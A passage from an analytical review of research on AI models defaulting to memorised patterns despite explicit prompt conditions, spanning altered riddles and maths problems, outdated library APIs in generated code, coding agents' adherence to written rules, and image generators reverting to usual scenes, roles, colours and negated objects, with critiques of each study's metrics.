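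The harm from reasoning also varies. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same in both modes. On the altered MATH500 problems, o4-mini improved from 26.5% at low reasoning effort to 38.5% at high effort.

Jang and colleagues also measured how far each response drifted towards the old solution. They turned every paragraph into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared it with both solutions:

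contamination = (paragraphs closer to the original solution) / (all paragraphs)

Accuracy changed little until this ratio reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. When reasoning models answered incorrectly, the ratio tended to rise as the response went on. A model can evidently recall the familiar solution and still recover if it soon abandons that solution.

The mathematics scores are less reliable than the puzzle scores. The paper prints six sample mathematics problems, three of which are faulty. One answer key includes x = −1, which makes the equation's denominator zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest value of a fraction, although the numbers 1 to 6 can be arranged to give 1/84. The third problem asks for the minimum of a sum that has no minimum. A model that reasons carefully could give a correct answer and be marked wrong, which would make reasoning look more harmful than it is.

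### Altered riddles

Unlike these tests, *The Riddle Riddle* by Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) includes a human comparison. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed.

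Nine models answered every item ten times, without extended reasoning. A hundred adults answered six items each, three of each type. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, counting unexpected answers as correct if they make logical sense. For the last column, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and checked how many it could complete almost word for word.

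| Model or group | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
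| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | – |

(The paper also gives estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between riddles. These put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 91% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 30% on the altered items.)

About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. Knowing the original riddle made this mistake more likely. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower, enough to reduce a 50% chance to 43%. Recall doesn't fully determine performance, however, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recalled the same number of riddles but scored 51 points apart on the altered versions. Gemini's score also suggests that the task isn't difficult for 2026 models in general.

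The human comparison is weak because most participants had no memorised answer to resist. People solved only half of the original riddles, and the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. Their 80.5% score on the altered questions shows that these make sense to people new to the riddles, but a fairer comparison would use people who know the originals by heart.

Older models had similar trouble with the larger set in *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), which contains 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The leading models solved nearly all the originals. On the variants, human graders marked 59.7% of o3's answers correct, 58.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 54.4% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 29.5% of GPT-4o's. The paper attributes the gap between o3 and GPT-4o to reasoning, but these are different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect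 of reasoning as Jang's can.

### Could the models have suspected a typing error?

A model that solves the familiar version of an altered puzzle may be treating the change as the user's mistake, which can be reasonable. If ten people misremember a famous puzzle for every one who alters it on purpose, the odds are 10 to 1 that the user wants the familiar answer. A model that answers on this basis still violates the stated condition, but the violation comes from an inference about what the user meant.

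Models sometimes judge an altered word to be a typo, and they can be wrong. In an experiment from *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), a program secretly replaced "the" with "doormat" in Qwen2.5-14B's own answer about the number of letters in the alphabet. The model called "doormat" a probable typo and attributed it to the user's question.

This explanation hardly fits the prize tasks. The instruction "Redefine π as 462" is deliberate, and so is a request for a quotation ending in "heavy." Resisting Correction does contain a spelling mistake, but the user asks for an exact copy and gives two examples of exact copying. The perfect human agreement supports this reading, although it can't show how the models interpreted the prompts.

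Fascendini and colleagues do not rule out that the model may have suspected a copying mistake. In the altered riddle, a man arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. "How is this possible?" is a strange question to ask about that, so a model that knows the original riddle could reasonably suspect an error. The instructions asked for one definitive answer and one sentence of explanation, which left little room to raise the doubt. The same objection applies to the puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL*.

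One puzzle from Jang and colleagues states that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model treated the "not" as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers then inserted a statement into Qwen3-32B's responses that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model had to follow the instructions. Three versions of this hint raised the model's score on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, with margins of error of six to eight points. On the original problems, the model scored 72.8% without a hint and 75.7% with the hint that had helped most on the altered ones.

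The model may have failed some problems because it suspected typos, but a large gap remained even after it was told there were none. Faulty answer keys could explain part of that gap. The researchers tested the hints only on the mathematics problems, not on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the model explicitly blamed a typo.

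## Code that ignores a stated interface

An odd condition in a riddle may be a typing error, but a program has to match the library it runs on, even when the library's interface looks like a mistake. The application programming interface (API) specifies the names of the functions a program can call, the parameters each one takes and their order, the types of value it accepts, and what it returns. Developers change these details between versions, so a complete specification also includes the version number.

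### From the prompt to the failed run

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, used to include a function, `scipy.histogram`, that counted how many values fell into each of a series of ranges. In one prompt, Ashik and colleagues tell the model that SciPy has dropped the function and that programs should call `numpy.histogram` directly. They include the documentation for `numpy.histogram` and ask for a short program that demonstrates it.

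A model that reverted to the old function would write something like `scipy.histogram(data, bins=10)`. The syntax is valid, and a programmer who learned SciPy years ago might approve the line, but it raises an error because the installed version of SciPy has no `histogram`. Another model might call `numpy.histogram` as instructed but invent a parameter, such as `bin_count=10`. That program also fails, but only the first is an override.

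Many overrides cause no error. Developers usually deprecate a function (mark it for later removal) well before they remove it, and until then old calls still work, perhaps with a warning. For example, a program that calls `np.unique` instead of the new `np.unique_values` runs without error because `np.unique` still exists.

Replacing a deprecated function's name with the new one may not be enough to update a call. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026) compared 210 deprecated functions with their replacements and found that the parameters differed in 86 of the pairs (41%).

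### 270 library changes

Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes from eight Python libraries for data analysis and machine learning, all in versions released after December 2023. They gave these to 11 models whose training data ended earlier, from the DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen families, plus GPT-4o mini. The models are old by 2026 standards, and none of the open ones has more than 34 billion parameters.

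The study uses two rates with different denominators. The adoption rate is the share of all programs that use the change at all, even incorrectly. A second model, GPT-5 mini, decided which programs qualified. The executable rate is the share of those programs that run without an error. Excluding the rest makes sense because a program that ignores the prompt and calls `np.unique` would otherwise count as a success. The table gives average percentages across the 11 models.

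| Kind of change | Number | Adopted, description only | Adopted, with documentation | Ran, description only | Ran, with documentation | Ran, with self-check added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function deprecated or removed | 45 | 59 | 95 | 46 | 77 | 79 |
| Function modified | 128 | 77 | 87 | 44 | 58 | 68 |
| Function added | 97 | 88 | 97 | 38 | 64 | 75 |
| Average of the three rows | | 75 | 93 | 43 | 66 | 74 |

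The 42.55% in the bottom row (43% after rounding) is a share of only the programs that adopted the change, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all generated programs. When the prompt contained only a short description, about 34% of all programs both adopted the change and ran, compared with 58% when the prompt included documentation. Even these programs may produce wrong results, since the study checked only that they ran.

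For the last column, the researchers asked the models to reason about the change before writing any code and then to check the result. In the check, which the paper calls self-reflection, the model had to confirm that the old function was absent and the parameters were valid, and rewrite the program if it failed. The executable rate rose from 66.4% to 73.9%, or 7.5 percentage points, and most of the gain came from the check rather than the reasoning. The 11.33% gain reported in the paper is relative.

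The models gained very little on removed functions, where checking for the old function should help most. They were already using the replacement in 95% of those programs, so there was little to correct. They gained more on modified and new functions, where the check caught mistakes in code that already used the right function.

### How many failures were overrides

Ashik and colleagues describe the problem as a conflict between memory and prompt, and conclude that models hold on to outdated patterns. However, 97 of the 270 changes are new functions, which have no old version to revert to. A model can still choose an older function with a similar purpose, as GPT-4o mini did with `np.unique`. But with the best prompt, 63% of the failures to adopt a new function were calls to functions that never existed in any version of the library, which is a different kind of error from using an outdated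 function.

With documentation, reasoning and the self-check, 195 of the 2,970 programs failed to adopt the change. The researchers labelled 42.1% of these failures as omissions, in which the program ignored the change. They labelled 16.4% as use of the old API alone, which is about 32 programs, or 1.1% of all 2,970. Another 12.3% mixed the old and new APIs.

That figure is probably too low as a count of overrides. The paper presents the `np.unique` program as an omission, although the model had replaced the specified function with a familiar one. Counting every omission and every mixed program as an override would bring the total to 138 programs, or 4.6%. About 208 more programs adopted the change but failed because of wrong parameters. Some of them may have used the old parameters, but the researchers did not count those cases separately.

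All these counts are rough. GPT-5 mini judged whether each program adopted the change, and its judgments matched human labels for 91.4% of 1,000 programs. Its 8.6% error rate is higher than the 6.6% of programs it marked as failing to adopt the change.

Of the 781 programs that adopted the change but didn't run, 47.9% failed for reasons unrelated to old interfaces, mainly syntax errors. The two smallest models produced 79 of the 173 failures to adopt a modified function, and larger models generally adopted more changes, which is also consistent with a lack of skill. On the capitals test, by contrast, larger models were more likely to stay with what they had memorised.

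Overrides may have been more common when the prompt only described the change. When a function had been removed, the models used the replacement named in the description in 59% of programs, and CodeLlama-13B did so in 16%. Many of the replacements were old enough for the models to know. But the researchers analysed failures only for the best prompt, so it is unknown how many of the other programs used the old function.

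Bae and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they first establish what program each model writes by default. When they told Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that a function in that program was deprecated, the models kept using it most of the time. When the prompt also named a replacement, programs that used the replacement were less often correct than programs that simply avoided the deprecated function. However, deprecated functions usually still work, so telling a model only that a function is deprecated does not forbid it from using that function.

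### Full documentation without the skill to use it

Companies often have internal libraries that never appear in public training data. Models have little prior knowledge of these libraries to fall back on, so they should be more likely to follow the documentation. In *Learning from Execution*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with two stand-ins, the array library ndonnx and Numba, which compiles Python code to run faster. In one condition, they gave the models the documentation for every function the task required, so a failed search could not have caused an error. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the model's program passed the tests.

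| Model | ndonnx, no documentation | ndonnx, all documentation | Numba, no documentation | Numba, all documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 12.2 | 44.8 | 26.1 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.3 | 51.5 | 52.9 | 53.5 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 34.9 | 56.2 | 52.4 | 56.7 |

Documentation helped a lot with ndonnx but hardly at all with Numba, where the starter code already gave strong hints. Numba is also a well-known public library, so it is a weak stand-in for a private one. No model reached 60% on ndonnx or Numba.

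Some of the failed programs contain errors of skill that have no obvious connection with a learned default. One program was supposed to scale each row of a table to a given mean but used the row's sum instead of its mean. Another combined arrays whose shapes didn't match.

A third program is harder to classify. It called `len(x)` on an ndonnx array, which doesn't support that operation, and then called `ndx.average`, which doesn't exist. Both calls would work in NumPy, with `np.average` in place of `ndx.average`. The model may have treated an unfamiliar library as if it were NumPy. If so, a prior contributed to the failure even though the model had never learned an old version of ndonnx.

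Li and colleagues then gave the models notes drawn from earlier attempts, including examples of code that had worked and warnings about calls that had failed. Adding the notes to several methods of retrieving documentation raised pass rates by an average of 18.4 percentage points. The gain suggests the models had lacked practical knowledge of how to use the functions, which a list of names and parameters doesn't provide.

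### When the prompt gives only a version number

Users often name a version and leave the model to infer the interface. The version number helps only if the model has learned which functions and parameters belong to that version.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, without tools or extended reasoning. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on unchanged ones. Stating the required version did not measurably improve scores, but adding a description of the function raised them by 10 to 20 points.

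In the task that tested whether models use version numbers, unchanged functions outnumbered changed ones by about five to one. A version number can't improve a call that is the same in every version, so an average over all calls could hide a modest gain on calls to the changed functions. That average is therefore not enough to conclude that models ignore version numbers. The description left out the function's name and said what the function should do, so it probably helped by making the request clearer.

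Some of the errors suggest that the models confused versions. Most wrong answers were real functions from the correct version that didn't suit the task, but a persistent share of the parameter errors would have been correct in a different version. The models had evidently learned something about several versions without keeping them apart. Such an error is an override only if the model would also have produced that form by default.

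Rasyidi and Faiz (2026), in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, ran each program under three versions of Qiskit, a library for quantum computing. When GPT-5.4, working in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, wrote code for version 1.3, 25% of its programs passed under that version and 69% passed under version 2.0. The researchers suggest that the model often wrote in the newer style regardless of the version requested.

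The gap is hard to interpret, however, because a program that produced the right result with a deprecation warning did not count as a pass. Programs written for the other versions also scored poorly under 1.3, so some of the gap may reflect these warnings. When the prompt asked for version 0.43, from 2023, 67% of GPT-5.4's programs passed under that version, so the model could write for an older version at least some of the time.

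*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) points out a different weakness in older benchmarks, which mostly compare generated code with an expected answer or look for deprecated names, without running the code under the requested version. Ashik and colleagues cite one such result, a deprecated-call rate of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. That rate measures how often models use outdated calls, but many of those calls may still have worked.

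### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model with tools to read files, edit them and run commands. It can look up an interface instead of relying on memory, and it can see an error message when a call fails. Both abilities should make overrides less common.

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and two OpenAI models, gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol, in Codex. The agents had to extend a small web application. The researchers chose six details that each had two correct options, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text, and wrote tests that accepted both.

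With no relevant examples in the project, the agents chose the same option in 359 of 360 runs. For instance, they always returned IDs as numbers. The researchers then rewrote the existing code to use the opposite option throughout and told the agents to follow the project's conventions. The agents abandoned their default in 359 of 360 runs, so a very consistent default can evidently be easy to displace.

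In a harder version of the experiment, the existing code matched the agents' default, and a written rule required something else. For example, all the existing code returned IDs as numbers, while the rule required text and stated that it took precedence over the existing code. Two agents, each tested on two details, followed such rules and passed the tests in 59 of 60 runs. Without a rule, they never chose the required option.

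The result held in four real open-source projects, where the agents succeeded in 117 of 120 runs. In two of the three failures, fewer than 2% of all runs, the agents reverted to the old, conventional form. In the third, the agent followed the rule but its code had a bug.

An example of the required code, with no statement about precedence, worked in only 38 of 60 runs. Sonnet 4.6 ignored the example about text IDs in all 15 runs. The single example conflicted with the whole project and the task did not specify which to follow, so these failures are closer to ambiguity than to an override.

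Agents may even follow written instructions too readily. Developers keep standing instructions in files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the tool loads at the start of each session, and often forget to update them. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), some files still specified a convention that the project had dropped. Across 40 projects, two agents mostly followed the outdated file. After the researchers added a sentence giving existing code precedence, the agents followed the code in nine out of ten choices.

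Agents also rarely alter an interface they have been given. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) removed the body of a function from a real project, kept its description and asked agents to write the missing code. It also had agents move, run and test existing functions. The agents changed the function's signature (its name and parameters) in less than 5% of cases, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The signatures were not chosen to be unusual, though, so the agents had no particular reason to change them.

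A more common fault, seen in 22% to 33% of the function-writing tasks, was that the agents skipped a file they needed or opened files they didn't need. An agent that hasn't opened the file defining an interface may guess a familiar one, but that would be a failure to read the interface rather than a decision to ignore it.

Results from ordinary projects look much worse. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared standing instructions with the changes that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex agents later made. They used a language model to write a small checking program for each instruction. Among 2,053 instructions that applied to at least one change, average compliance was 59.8%. The agents always followed 54.4% of these instructions and never followed 37.3%.

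The group at 0% could reflect either a strong default that instructions can't shift or faulty checking programs. One of the researchers inspected 94 of these programs and found that only 67 checked the instruction faithfully. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction, such as a particular filename, as a literal requirement. A program with that mistake could fail every change, however well the agent had followed the instruction. Each instruction also had few relevant changes to check, with a median of three. Other programs favoured the agents by reporting compliance whenever they found no evidence of a violation.

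The study also doesn't establish what the agents did when they broke an instruction, so its 37.3% figure doesn't measure how often they reverted to convention. The instructions were less clear-cut than those in Zhu's test. A typical file contained about 24, whereas Zhu and colleagues tested one explicit rule at a time and stated its priority.

No study yet gives a reliable rate for overrides in everyday agent work. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that agents submitted to software projects, but left the agents' use of deprecated features to later research. In *Update from Hell* (2026), agents had an hour to upgrade a project's libraries and could inspect files and run commands. Even Claude Opus 4.8 left many upgrades unfinished or broken, though upgrades can fail for many reasons besides a learned prior.

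Running the code helps an agent notice an override only when the override breaks something. If a program calls `scipy.histogram` after its removal, the agent gets an error and can look for the replacement. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a familiar function that still works gives the agent no sign that it should consult the documentation. Tests don't expose the override either if they accept both forms. Zhu's tests accepted both, so a program that ignored the rule about text IDs could still pass all of them.

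## Images that revert to the usual scene

Unlike a program that calls a missing function, an image generator produces no error when its output departs from the prompt, so someone has to check the image. In large tests, researchers use vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, for most of this checking. These models make mistakes, and they also have learned priors.

### Altered physical laws

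The swimming pool with infinitely strong surface tension comes from CF-World, a test that Lei and colleagues released in June 2026. It contains 1,092 scenarios drawn from school physics, chemistry, biology, geography and sociology, each with three prompts. The first asks for the ordinary scene, here a person wading in a pool. The second states the altered law and describes the result, so the model only has to draw it. The third states only the altered law, so the model must also work out the result. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 3,000 candidate scenarios, and the researchers kept those that at least two of five reviewers approved.

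Gemini 3 Pro also wrote questions about each picture, and two judges, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL, answered them with marks from 0 to 1. Half to two thirds of the score depends on whether the picture shows the required outcome, and the rest on image quality and whether the surroundings fit the law. If the ordinary picture scores below 0.5, both altered scores become zero. The researchers set this threshold by asking people whether the main subject was recognisable in 150 ordinary pictures, and it matched their answers 94% of the time.

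To summarise how well a model copes with the altered law, they define a Prior Resistance Rate:

PRR = L2 / √L1

Here L1 is the model's average score on ordinary prompts, and L2 is its average when the prompt spells out the unusual result. For Nano Banana Pro, a Google model, the formula gives 0.76 / √0.93, or about 0.79. PRR isn't a rate, despite its name. If two models both have an L2 of 0.40 but have L1 scores of 0.64 and 0.81, their PRRs are 0.50 and 0.44, so the model that does better on ordinary prompts gets the lower PRR.

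The table gives the Gemini judge's scores, with the Qwen judge's PRR in the last column. The last four models are closed, meaning their makers offer them only as a service.

| Model | Ordinary scene | Unusual result stated | Unusual result left to infer | PRR | PRR, Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
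| Show-o2 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Z-Image | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Nano Banana | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
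| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Every model scored lower on altered scenes, and scores dropped far more for the open models than for the closed ones. The scores are averages of partial marks, so Qwen-Image's 0.38 doesn't mean that 38% of its pictures followed the law. Some failed pictures showed the ordinary scene and others were wrong in other ways, but the scores don't separate the two, so CF-World gives no rate of overrides.

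The scores may also favor Nano Banana Pro, because Gemini 3 Pro, a model from the same family, wrote and marked the test. The Qwen judge, which was instructed to look for flaws, gave Nano Banana Pro 0.67 for stated results, compared with Gemini's 0.76. But it also scored all four closed models well above every open one, so the gap doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

### Do stronger models resist the prior less?

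Lei and colleagues argue that models that make better ordinary pictures often have lower PRRs, because stronger priors interfere with unusual scenes. In their example, over five repeated runs with the Qwen judge, Qwen-Image scored higher than FLUX.2-dev on ordinary scenes (0.837 to 0.815) but lower when the prompt stated the unusual result (0.338 to 0.425).

A few pairs of models fit the claim, but models that draw ordinary scenes better generally also do better on altered ones. Under the Gemini judge, FLUX.2-dev is ahead of Qwen-Image on ordinary scenes too, so that pair no longer supports the claim. Ranking all 14 models by ordinary score and by PRR gives almost the same order, with a correlation of +0.97. Among the ten open models, the correlation is +0.92 under the Gemini judge and +0.66 under the Qwen judge.

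BAGEL-CoT, which is BAGEL with a written reasoning step before drawing, scored higher than BAGEL on ordinary scenes and on both kinds of altered scene. When the models had to infer the result, BAGEL-CoT scored 0.285 over five runs and BAGEL scored 0.172. Reasoning made several language models worse at altered puzzles by leading them back to the familiar solution, but it had no such effect here.

These results don't show that a strong prior helps. A high ordinary score reflects how well a model draws and follows the prompt, as well as its knowledge of what is usual, and the 0.5 threshold lowers altered scores especially for weak models. The table doesn't separate these effects. We also can't explain the closed models' lead, because they differ from the open ones in too many undisclosed ways.

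### Rules, rare pairs and renamed objects

Three follow-up experiments on the open models investigate why altered scenes are hard. The first removes most of the drawing by using simple symbols, with 198 prompts that apply 33 rules to them, such as gravity pulling left, right or up. The second removes most of the reasoning by asking for two things that rarely appear together, and compares the result with that for a common pair. The third replaces the names of the key objects or attributes with descriptions in the CF-World prompts that state the unusual result.

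In the table, "unified" models use one system both to interpret and to generate images. The last column is the gain from using descriptions.

| Model | Type | Ordinary rules | Altered rules | Common pairs | Rare pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA 1.5 | Diffusion | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Z-Image | Diffusion | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| FLUX.2-dev | Diffusion | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
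| Qwen-Image | Diffusion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | Unified | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Show-o2 | Unified | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | Unified | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| BAGEL | Unified | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| BAGEL-CoT | Unified | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| OmniGen2 | Unified | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

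The models averaged only 0.38 on ordinary rules, and altering the rules lowered the average by just 0.05, so most of the shortfall comes from a lack of skill. Qwen-Image, the paper's example of a model held back by its prior, scored no lower with altered rules. Only Janus-Pro fell to 37% of its ordinary score, though the paper describes this collapse as if it applied to rule scores in general. The other nine models kept at least 76% of theirs.

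Rare pairs give better evidence of a prior, because the models could draw common pairs almost perfectly but scored an average of 0.12 lower on rare ones. But the proportional loss was similar in both experiments. Models kept about 87% of their score when a rule changed and 88% when a pair became rare. The low scores support the paper's conclusion that rules are the main bottleneck, but they don't show that priors interfere more with rules than with objects.

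If the word "water" leads models to draw ordinary water, describing the substance without naming it should help. It did, but by only 0.01 to 0.09. For SANA, Janus-Pro and BAGEL-CoT, the gain was no larger than the usual variation between runs. The experiment also did not test reworded versions of the ordinary prompts, so some of the gain may come from the added detail.

Lei and colleagues infer from these gains that diffusion models tie their priors to particular words, while unified models hold them at a deeper level that rewording can't affect. Yet the unified models Show-o2, Lumina-DiMOO and OmniGen2 gained more than the diffusion models SANA and Qwen-Image. Without FLUX.2-dev, the average gain is 0.03 for both types, so the theory of two kinds of failure depends on a single model, which is weak evidence.

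### Reversed roles

Asked for a mouse chasing a cat, an image model may draw a cat chasing a mouse. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this with ten actions, including chasing, riding and feeding. Each action had a usual pairing and its reversal, so the objects and the action stayed the same and only the roles changed. Five models, all old by 2026 standards, produced 800 pictures each. An automatic judge scored every picture against both versions, and the researchers defined the bias as

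β = score for the opposite roles − score for the requested roles

A positive β means that the picture looks more like the opposite of the request. The scores in the table are out of 100.

| Model | Usual roles requested: match to usual | Usual roles requested: match to reversed | Reversed roles requested: match to usual | Reversed roles requested: match to reversed | β for reversed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
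| SDXL | 84.0 | 57.7 | 79.7 | 56.6 | +23.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.6 | 53.3 | 73.6 | 56.4 | +17.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 84.9 | 51.3 | 80.4 | 59.5 | +20.9 |
| AuraFlow2 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 84.7 | 74.6 | +10.1 |
| DALL-E 3 | 88.3 | 60.6 | 84.9 | 68.9 | +16.0 |

Unlike CF-World, this test checks whether the wrong picture matches the default, and in all five models it does. The judge may also be biased toward the usual roles, which would raise every β. Comparing the two prompts removes this bias if it is constant. When the request changed from usual to reversed roles, the match to the reversed roles rose by 13.8 points for AuraFlow2 and 8.3 for DALL-E 3, but fell by 1.1 for SDXL. As far as the judge could tell, SDXL drew much the same picture when the prompt reversed who was chasing whom.

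The paper states that larger models are at least as biased as smaller ones, but its overall scores don't support this. The two largest models it lists, AuraFlow2 and DALL-E 3, have the lowest β.

A mouse chasing a boy is also rare, but the models could draw it, which suggests that rarity alone isn't the problem. When the prompt asks for a mouse chasing a cat, the request competes with the common picture of a cat chasing a mouse, and there is no similarly common picture of a boy chasing a mouse. The control is well chosen, though the evidence from it is mainly sample pictures.

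To test the idea further, the researchers trained SDXL on pictures that each contained half of the unusual scene, such as a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat. This lowered β from 23.1 to 7.9, mostly because the match to the usual roles fell from 79.7 to 65.8. The match to the requested roles rose only from 56.6 to 57.9. The training evidently weakened the default without making the requested scene much more accurate, although people preferred the new pictures to the original SDXL's in 69% of comparisons.

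### Exact colours

A picture of one flat colour has no objects to arrange, so any gradient or texture is clearly something the model added. In *Exploring the AI Obedience*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to fill a canvas with one of 29 named colours. Their error score averages two measures of distance from the target colour and three of unwanted variation, and a perfect image scores zero. The closed models, GPT-Image-2, Seedream 5 and Nano Banana 2, scored between 0.049 and 0.053. The open models scored between 0.057 (FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image) and 0.091 (FLUX.1).

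The closed models did better because their canvases were more even, but Qwen-Image had the smallest error in simple distance from the target colour, at 0.122, compared with 0.137 for GPT-Image-2. Some of the measured error arises because a colour name doesn't specify one exact colour. The target for "red" is RGB (185, 40, 66), so a canvas of pure red (255, 0, 0) would be off by 24% of the greatest possible distance. The target for "white" is a pale grey.

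Numerical colour codes remove that ambiguity, and five open models did worse with them. Qwen-Image's distance from the target was 0.156, and the others' distances ranged from 0.288 to 0.397. These errors don't show that a prior overrode the prompt, because a model may never have learned which colour a code such as #9966CC stands for. There is also no obvious default colour for the model to revert to.

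Three examples from Qwen-Image come closer. When told to put one colour on the left 31.5% of the image and another on the rest, the model split the image in half. A model that was just bad at measuring would be more likely to miss by a little, so the even split looks like a learned layout. When asked for a plain purple canvas without water ripples, the model drew ripples. The third example is less useful because the prompt described #9966CC, which is purple, as typical of rusted iron. The researchers reported that this description improved accuracy and attribute the improvement to a helpful association. All three are single cases without success rates.

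Li and colleagues attribute the errors to a learned preference for rich, attractive pictures, and see the small gains from extra training as support. Training on colour codes barely changed OmniGen2's error, which went from 0.217 to 0.212. However, it cut Janus-Pro's from 0.191 to 0.045, which suggests that Janus-Pro had mainly lacked this kind of training. For Qwen-Image, the paper reports two different results, 0.048 and 0.079, for what appears to be the same test.

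### Things that must be absent

The ripples are a case of a wider problem with words such as "no" and "without". Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, paired prompts that ask for something with prompts that rule it out. One pair has a tiger present in a jungle clearing and then absent from it. They gave about 152,000 pairs to each of three open models and up to 1,200 to each of three closed ones. Automatic judges estimated how clearly the thing appeared in each picture, and the researchers subtracted one estimate from the other:

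NSI = presence when requested − presence when ruled out

A perfect model would score 1. The open models scored 0.038 (FLUX.2 klein), 0.031 (Qwen-Image-2512) and 0.020 (Stable Diffusion 3.5). GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and Nano Banana 0.090. Midjourney v7, tested on a small set, scored 0.027, no better than the open models. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored about 3.5 times the open models' average.

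These low numbers are partly due to the judges. On average, two of the three judges gave nearly the same estimate for both pictures in a pair, and only the third clearly told them apart. People who looked at 600 pairs from FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image-2512 counted 6.2% as clear successes, compared with 0.5% for the automatic method. They still found the forbidden thing in 87.3% of the pictures that should not have contained it.

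Whether this is an override depends on what the model would have drawn if the prompt hadn't mentioned the excluded object. Desks often have lamps on them, so a lamp in a picture of "a desk without a lamp" could come from what the model has learned about desks or from the word "lamp" in the prompt. A plain purple canvas has no ripples by default, so if ripples appear, the word "ripples" is the more likely cause. Testing a third prompt, "a desk", would separate the two explanations, but the pairs don't include one.

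Training captions help explain the effect of the word, because they describe what a picture contains and seldom mention what it lacks. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026) reports explicit negation in about 0.4% of the captions in COCO and 0.6% of those in LAION-400M, two widely used image collections. A model trained on such captions is therefore likely to draw anything the prompt names. In line with this, all three open models did better when the prompt named something to draw by using an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", than when it used "no" or "not".

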